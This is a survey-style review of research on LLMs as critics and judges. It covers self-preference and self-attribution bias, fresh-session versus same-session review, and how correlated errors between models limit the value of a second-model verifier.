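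*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labels do affect how models rate work. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked sets of 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. The models then rated the sets on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The prompt described each set either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and the label was sometimes false.

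Judges scored identical sets 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the sets were labelled as their own than when they were labelled as another model's, regardless of who had actually chosen them. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled work, six of the ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

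The two results are closer than they sound. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues might have called a similar shift small. The tasks also differ. The quality of story elements is a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence the score than it does with a security hole. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and it lowered the scores for feasibility.

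A developer can avoid the question by not naming the author in the critic's prompt. A label saying that another model wrote the work may lead some critics to rate it more harshly, but Chae and colleagues did not test whether harsher ratings are more accurate.

### A fresh session against an ordinary self-review

If reviewing work in the session that produced it makes a model lenient, a review in a new session should find more errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model did all the reviewing. One group of reviews took place in the original session, and another added a second review in that session. Two more groups used new sessions, one with only the work and the other with the work and the original request.

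Song scored each list of findings on precision (the share of findings that matched a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found). The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
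| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session beat the second review in the same session (p = 0.004). It did not significantly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), and it found slightly fewer of the planted errors. Precision was low partly because the scoring counts a genuine problem as a false alarm if nobody planted it.

These results revise the first version of the paper, which reported that new sessions beat every alternative, a conclusion drawn from the first of three runs. Song later checked the records and excluded one run of single same-session reviews, because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. With that run included, the advantage of new sessions over a single same-session review would have been significant (p = 0.043). Language also complicates the remaining result, because the same-session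 reviews were in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, while the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors.

The small difference between a new session and a single self-review seems to conflict with the findings of Khullar and colleagues. This may be because Song planted the errors, whereas Khullar and colleagues had each model judge patches it had written, where the bias was strongest. The requests also differed, and a model asked to list problems may be less lenient than one asked to give a score or approve a change. No experiment has varied these two factors together, so this explanation is a guess.

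### A fresh copy against a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It compares reviews of the same 30 pieces of work by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in new sessions. The full experiment had 900 sessions, including the earlier ones.

Switching to another developer's model did not by itself produce a better critic. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 score of any single reviewer, but its lead over Claude in a new session was not significant. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below even Claude's review in the original session.

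Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Of all the errors that either model found, both found 41.2%. The overlap between separate sessions of Claude alone was 52.2%, so two runs of one model already differ on nearly half of what they find. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a comparison without this kind of same-model baseline. Codex and Claude Opus reviewed the same code change, and each found problems that the other missed. Neither model reviewed the change twice under the same conditions, so the differences between model families could not be separated from ordinary variation between runs.

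A developer who wants two reviews could use Claude twice or use Claude and GPT-5.4 once each. In Song's data, the mixed pair found 56.7% of the planted errors and the two Claude reviews found 42.7%, a significant difference (p = 0.006). But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from combining different models or from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material. The models also ran in different software with different system instructions, which makes the cause harder to identify.

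Tanveer's olympiad experiment compared a fresh copy of the writer with gpt-oss-20b and also gave no simple ranking. Both experiments are small, and neither settles whether a critic from another model family is better than a fresh copy of the writer when the two models are equally capable.

### What a fresh context cannot show

A new session is enough to remove the leniency a model shows when the work appears in its own turn, but the critic loses any information that exists only in the old session. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured this loss. The title refers to a Google workflow in which one long session (the elephant) drafts a software design with a developer, and new sessions without that history (the goldfish) review it.

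Farrag planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents and paired each document with a scripted conversation between a developer and a model. In one example, the developer asks for pending commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design specifies five minutes. The design is clear and consistent, so a reader who hasn't seen the conversation has no reason to object. The same Claude Opus model reviewed every document in new sessions, with and without the conversation.

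| Type of defect | Found with the document alone | Found with the document and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed decision left out | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| Conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| Error visible in the document | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The 0.2% is low by design, because Farrag discarded any planted conflict that a reader could detect from the document alone. The figures for omitted decisions are more informative. Some omissions leave a visible gap, as when a design requires event logging but doesn't specify how tests avoid writing to disk. Others leave no trace, and repeating the review helps little with those. Of the 141 omitted decisions, the reviewer with only the document found 79 in all three runs and 43 in none.

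Another model has the same difficulty if it reads the same document, because the requirement is still missing. Adding reviewers and stages did not solve this in Farrag's tests. Google's five-stage review, run with MiMo, a model from a different developer, found only six of 141 conflicts with the conversation. With Claude Opus, the five-stage review took about five times as long as a single review and found slightly fewer planted defects overall.

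Giving the critic the conversation brought back the missing requirements and barely changed how well it detected visible errors. But this was a mild test of self-attribution bias. The prompt presented the conversation as the critic's own, but a separate session had written it, and the critic had not produced the document. A critic that had drafted the document in the same session might be more lenient.

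A developer can instead pass on the requirements and withhold the rest of the conversation. *Procedura* uses this kind of design for its 3D models. The critic receives a reference image, views of the current 3D model, the program and a record of earlier complaints, but not the writer's conversation. Removing the whole refinement stage lowered the system's quality score from 0.828 to 0.800. The researchers did not compare this critic with one inside the writer's session, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from withholding the conversation.

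Requirements may also distract a critic from errors that are visible without them. In *Cross-Context Review*, new sessions that also saw the original request scored lower than those that saw only the work, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). The material a critic needs therefore depends on the errors it is meant to catch. Two reviews, one with the requirements and one without, would cover both types of error and could still use a single model.

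A fresh context also leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. If a model has wrongly learned that a function accepts negative numbers, it will carry the same error into a new session. The small models in Tsui's study failed to correct about nine in ten of their own errors even when the errors appeared in a user's message, and some of those failures probably reflect missing knowledge. A second model can help in such cases if it has the knowledge the first lacks.

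Sometimes the critic needs a source to check against. Song used new Claude sessions to review a draft of *Cross-Context Review*. One session found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that did not match the tables. A later session that focused on the references found wrong author names in seven of 15 entries, which the earlier review had missed. Song suggests that models tend not to question citations because they cannot verify them without outside tools.

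Access to independent evidence may matter more than the number of models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites a September 2026 experiment with 2,880 scenarios. A vote among different models that read the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%.

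## Do models favour their own work when they judge it?

A model that writes a draft and then reviews it in a new session may still judge its own work too leniently. Most of the evidence comes from models used as judges, which score answers or choose the better of two. The judge normally sees neither the author's name nor the conversation behind an answer, so any favouritism has to come from the text. This is called self-preference, and it differs from self-attribution bias, which comes from the conversation.

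### When is choosing your own answer a bias?

A judge may pick its own answer over another model's because its answer is better. If the two answers are equally good and the judge consistently picks its own, that is self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls it harmful self-preference when a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer doesn't distinguish these cases.

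Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate merit from bias with an equation. Let *w* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is the better one, according to an answer key or an independent judge. Let *m* be how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better, and *h* how often it does so when that answer is worse. Then

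bias = (how often the judge picks itself) − *w* = (1 − *w*)*h* − *w*(1 − *m*)

The term (1 − *w*)*h* is credit the judge has not earned, and *w*(1 − *m*) is merit it has failed to recognise.

Suppose a judge and a rival model answer 100 questions, with only the judge right on 70 and only the rival right on the other 30. The judge picks its own answer 78 times, 66 times when it is right and 12 times when it is wrong. A perfect judge would have picked its own answer 70 times, so the bias is 8 points, which is the 12 wrong answers of its own that it picked minus the four right ones it rejected. Comparing the 78 with an even split would overstate the bias as 28 points.

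Some of the 12 undeserved wins may not be favouritism. A judge that could not solve a question may accept any model's wrong answer to it. If this judge would also have accepted another model's wrong answers to nine of those 30 questions, favouritism explains only three of the 12 wins.

### Two explanations from 2024

The first detailed explanation of why models favour their own work was that they recognise it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between summaries. The models tended to favour their own. GPT-4 could tell which summaries it had written with 73.5% accuracy, without any training for the task.

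The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or readability of summaries, fell on the same line. In one of the two sets of articles, swapping the author labels also made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switch to the summary that carried their name. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that the correlation did not prove that recognition causes preference.

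Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges like familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*)

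A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that text. If the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model usually has low perplexity on its own writing.

The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues took the difference, 0.52, as the bias. However, people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, and the other 278 may include many near ties, on which any judge would agree with people less often.

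Most of the open models in the study favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and the preference was about as strong for other writers' answers as for the models' own. A judge could therefore prefer its own text without recognising it. But the researchers could not test GPT-4, the most biased judge, because they could not obtain its perplexity values.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and neither had an objective measure of which answer was right.

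### What answer keys and a control group changed

Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Eleven open models each judged their own answers against those of the same seven other models. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges. They chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly justified. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in about 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer.

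When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, though, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. This is compatible with the 97% because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. If a judge is right on 95 of 100 questions and picks itself on all of those and on four of the other five, it is correct 96% of the times it picks itself, yet it also picks itself on 80% of the questions it got wrong. The rate on wrong answers matters more for a critic, whose job is to object when the draft is wrong.

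Roytburg and colleagues found a confound in this second figure. The questions that reveal harmful self-preference are all ones the judge got wrong, so it may judge any answer to them badly. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the right answer the same. They then measured self-preference as the increase in the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer when the judge wrote that answer itself.

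They applied this control to four earlier experiments with a total of 37,448 comparisons, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen, Wei and colleagues. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

| Judge | Task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
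|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The average covers large differences between judges. Some of the larger models kept an excess of about 20 points, although the figure for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics rests on only 20 wrong answers. On news summaries, the task on which the self-recognition explanation was based, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to vote for their own weaker summaries than for weaker summaries by another model. This result removes much of the early evidence that they favoured themselves unfairly, but it depends on GPT-5's judgements of which summaries were weaker.

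The control could give a misleading result if the substitute answers were easier or harder to reject than the originals. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and again with substitutes from models of similar accuracy. The results were consistent but less precise.

The control also weakened the case for a proposed remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and the least when they had been trained to reason at length. Measured against the control, asking ordinary models to reason step by step had mixed effects, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more.

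### Judging answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own answers over equally good ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday requests. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models judged its own answers against equal ones from other models. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times.

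Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose the one the researchers had designated 43.4% of the time. Subtracting this baseline gives a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229.

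The baseline corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the answers, but probably not for stylistic preferences. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. "Equal quality" is also only approximate, since the automatic labels agreed with three human experts' groupings 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult pairs.

One remedy is to have judges compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take the majority of the five verdicts. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the strongly biased models.

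### Grading one answer against a checklist

Checklist grading is closer to a critic's work, because the judge examines a single answer and decides whether it meets each requirement. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models both as writers and as judges. One test used 5,685 checks on solutions to 177 programming problems, and running the code showed which checks each solution passed. Another used medical conversations with about 48,000 criteria, with a majority vote of five models standing in for the correct verdicts.

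Their measure divides the share of failed requirements that a judge wrongly marks as met in its own work by the same share for unrelated models' work. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | Correct verdicts on code | Ratio for its own code | Ratio for relatives' code | Ratio for its own medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
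| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.12 |

GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it gave the right verdict on 97% of the code checks, and a ratio can be large even when both shares are small. The ratio may also be high partly because GPT-5's failures are harder to spot than other models' failures. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the solutions by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and to zero in the easiest.

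A majority vote of five models from different developers, including GPT-5, still wrongly passed GPT-5's failed checks at 4.2 times the rate for unrelated models' work. The other four models didn't write GPT-5's code, so some of the original ratio probably reflects errors that are hard to spot. On the medical conversations, which are scored from 0 to 100, GPT-5 rated itself about four points too high relative to how it rated other models.

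Pombal and colleagues also tested the two explanations from 2024, self-recognition and familiarity, on nine open models. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not, which supports self-recognition. Familiarity did not fully explain the preference, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the answers with the lowest perplexity. But recognition may not be the cause, since a judge may claim an answer as its own because it agrees with the answer.

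### Relatives and students

Switching to another model from the same developer may not remove the bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models score one another's answers to 596 prompts and compared the scores with human ratings. They estimated

judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own work + bonus for relatives' work

The method allows leniency and sensitivity to vary by judge, so a judge that is generous to everyone does not count as biased. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own work. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Self-preference added around 0.02 to scores on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1, which is small but enough to reorder closely matched models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that the method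 can mistake a difference in taste for bias if judges and people disagree about, say, the ideal length of an answer.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily answer quality can distort such measurements. Judges from four open model families compared answers from all four, but no model judged its own answers. In a simple comparison of each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen favoured its family by 16 points and Yi did not favour its family at all. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's were the weakest.

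The researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Each family therefore scored 7.6 points higher with its own judge, and the average gap across the four families was 6.7 points.

Familiarity may explain much of this advantage. The judges' average token probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from their own family and 4 for the rest. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not treat that as proof that familiarity causes the effect.

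A judge can also favour a model from another developer that learned from the judge's outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues call this *preference leakage* in their 2025 paper of that name. It can arise when the judge is the model that produced the training data, when one of the two descends from the other, or when both belong to the same family.

To measure whether judges favour models trained on their own answers, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models, the "students", on each set of answers, then asked the three large models to compare the students. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that rate and another judge's rate for the same student. If the related judge gives a student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives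 it 40%, the average is 50%. The score is 20%, because 60 is 20% higher than 50.

For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with one small model and 27.9% with the other. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the scores were close to zero. Every large score involved Gemini, so we can't tell from these three judges how common the problem is. Leakage grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so someone choosing a critic may not be able to tell whether it is related to the writer in this way.

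### Disguising the author

If judges favour work they recognise, disguising that work should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Five models answered reading-comprehension questions and explained their choices, and each then compared its own answer with another model's. The researchers looked at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

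Replacing two words with synonyms in an answer the judge had written made it harder for the judge to recognise, and the judge became more likely to choose the right answer. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human raters found the edited versions equal in quality. In a programming test, rewriting code in a different style without changing what it did also reduced harmful self-preference.

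Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer. Both answers now read like the judge's own work, but self-recognition and harmful self-preference went up. Without a difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with and identified it as its own.

A further experiment separated each model's style from its opinion by attaching its explanation to the other model's answer. The three stronger judges became more likely to accept the right answer when their own explanation accompanied it, so style still influenced them. The two weaker judges became less accurate. Disguising style can therefore weaken its influence, but it cannot make a judge reject a conclusion that matches its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that self-preference depends on both response style and the data used in post-training,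 the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### From judging to criticising

Tests in which a judge chooses between two answers are only indirect evidence about a critic, which usually sees a single draft and has to find its flaws. A judge that sees a right answer beside the wrong one has a clue that the critic lacks. But comparing answers also seems to encourage favouritism. Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they checked one answer against requirements. Their single-answer results are the best guide here, although the judges received the requirements, which a critic often lacks, and gave only yes/no verdicts.

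A model can also underrate its own work, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the equal-quality test. A critic with this bias might report flaws in sound drafts. A developer can check for both biases by giving the critic correct and incorrect drafts, some its own and some by other models, and comparing its error rates.

Using a different model as the critic removes self-preference by definition, but the new critic may have other biases. Chae and colleagues list several biases that earlier researchers found in judges, including preferences for longer answers and for a particular emotional tone. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs. A critic that reads only one draft avoids this problem, but length or tone may still sway it. It may also share the writer's mistaken belief and so miss the error.

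## Which differences between models make a critic more useful?

A critic that shares the writer's mistaken belief will tend to approve the mistake, even if it has no bias towards the writer. How often this happens depends on how accurate the two models are and how much their errors overlap.

Suppose the writer and the critic would each get a share *q* of questions wrong if they answered alone. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one model's errors give no clue to the other's, and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions. The share of questions that both get wrong is then

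*q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. Dividing by *q* gives the fraction of the writer's errors that the critic also makes, *q* + *r*(1 − *q*). If both models err on 20% of questions, the critic shares 20% of the writer's errors when *r* = 0 and 60% when *r* = 0.5. Switching to an equally accurate critic from another company therefore helps only if it lowers *r*.

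A new critic usually differs in accuracy too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a version of the equation for unequal error rates *q*₁ and *q*₂:

*q*₁*q*₂ + *r* × √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) × *q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

A more accurate critic can be the better choice even when its errors are more like the writer's. For example, if a writer errs on 20% of questions, a critic that errs on 10% and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the writer's will share 40% of the writer's errors. A critic that errs on 30%, with a correlation of only 0.2, will share 48%.

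Real critics don't follow this arithmetic exactly. A critic that would have got a question wrong may still find a mistake in the writer's working, or reject the writer's answer because its own wrong answer is different. A critic that would have got the question right may accept a wrong draft because it looks plausible.

### Measuring how alike two models are

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of model similarity called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It builds on an older measure that counts how often two models are both right or both wrong. That count is misleading on its own because accurate models often agree by chance. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%.

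The older measure corrects for chance but treats any two wrong answers as agreement. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, which matters because a critic that reaches a different wrong answer may still object to the writer's. CAPA also uses the probabilities the models give each option, not just their top choices.

On multiple-choice questions, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *c*.
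2. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. Two unrelated models would agree at a rate of *e* = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) × *s*, where *s* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). This assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.
3. CAPA is (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

For example, suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 × ⅓, or about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

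Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to study judges. Nine open models marked answers by 39 models to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% right against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The family bias described earlier may be part of a wider preference for similar models.

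A second experiment used weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model (the student) learns from the answers of a smaller one (the teacher) and can end up better than it. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the student gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The students also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher got right but a copy of the student trained on the true answers got wrong. The teacher had apparently passed on knowledge that the student lacked. These results are encouraging for the use of dissimilar critics, but the evidence is indirect because no model criticised or revised anything.

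Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy. Models from different developers made more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the trend. If this trend continues, the best available critics for a strong writer will also be the ones most likely to share its errors.

### How much does the developer matter?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing leaderboard results to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed in 42% of such cases, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on another, pairs agreed in 60%, compared with 33%. Some of this excess agreement may come from wrong options that would tempt almost anyone.

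Sharing a developer raised agreement between two models by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second, after accounting for accuracy. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on the first leaderboard, the only one where the researchers could check it. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more than two average models did, by about 5 points on the first leaderboard and 13.5 on the second. On the second leaderboard, high accuracy therefore raised agreement more than a shared developer did.

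Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

Studies from 2026 measured error correlations in newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from each model's internal activity whether the model treated a claim as true. The last two columns of the table apply the first equation to these correlations, assuming both models err on 20% of questions.

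| Test | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Writer's errors shared, same family | Writer's errors shared, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 62% | 57% |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 52% | 50% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true/false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 49% | 41% |

These improvements are modest, and the differences Gorbett and colleagues observed were even smaller. With one kind of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairs from different families shared slightly more errors. The results for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to how many errors a particular pair will share. However, the models in this test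 judged fixed claims, and a critic judging a writer's own work might share more of the writer's errors.

Using a different model from the writer as the critic seems to matter more than using one from a different model family. In a separate test by Chen, repeated answers from one model had an error correlation of 0.80, while answers from six different models of similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in small models' rough numerical estimates. The correlation was 0.91 between two estimates by the same model and 0.59 between estimates by different models, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest.

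Other measured correlations between models vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Events that would have surprised any forecaster may explain part of that, although human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.12 across 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Both papers correlate the size of each model's deviation, not just whether it was right, so their figures can't be used in the equations above.

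*Beyond Self-Checking* is a workshop paper on a system that matches writers with dissimilar critics. Its abstract gives correlations of 0.54 between model families and 0.77 within them, but does not say what was correlated. It could be the models' errors or the confidence scores that the system uses. Only error correlations could show how many of the writer's mistakes a critic would share.

### What a critic adds when it filters answers

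*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between critics from the writer's own model family and critics from other families. The study tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku, general knowledge and science. The critic, which the paper calls a verifier, received a problem and a solution, reasoned about them, and accepted or rejected the solution. After a rejection, the writer could try again from scratch. The study therefore measures the value of a critic's verdict, but not of its advice to a fixer.

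Lu and colleagues measured this value by *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the writer's unaided accuracy. Let *a* be the writer's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and *u* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Right answers that pass make up *at* of the total and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − *a*)*u*, so

verifier gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*u*) − *a*

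Suppose a writer produces 100 answers and 60 are right. A critic that accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones passes 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 0.22 over the writer alone. If the critic accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, it passes 24 of them, so only 69% of the accepted answers are right and the gain falls to 0.09.

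The critic's own accuracy can hide this difference. A critic that accepts every answer from a writer with 90% accuracy gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, but its gain is zero. Verifier gain measures the long-run result of unlimited attempts, and it ignores the extra attempts needed when the critic rejects right answers. Lu and colleagues ran the loop on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts, and the measured gains closely followed the predicted ones.

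On average, critics from a different model family than the writer produced the largest gains, critics from the same family produced smaller ones, and models checking their own answers produced the smallest. Critics also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the writer's. Lu and colleagues measured this similarity by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

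Stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Any error left in the final solution has already passed these checks, so the same model is likely to miss it again. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other model families.

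The three averages are not quite comparable, however, because they involve different writers. When a strong model checks its own answers, the writer is strong, but when it checks answers from other families, the writer is often weak. A writer that is right 95% of the time cannot gain more than five percentage points from any critic, and a weak writer's errors may be easier to spot. Comparing several critics of equal accuracy on the same writer's answers would remove this problem.

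All the models were open-weight, so anyone can download them, and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Nobody has repeated the full comparison with the strongest models of late 2026. Those models also reason before answering, so they may gain just as little from checking themselves, but a critic from another family could help them less if strong models' errors have become more alike.

### Training data, training methods and size

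Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, so researchers can hardly test its effect separately. Models built on the same base model give some idea of it. Kim and colleagues' data include a Llama model that can read images and is based on the text-only Llama line. On one leaderboard, it and a text-only Llama model gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A critic made by giving the writer's base model some extra training may therefore keep most of the writer's blind spots.

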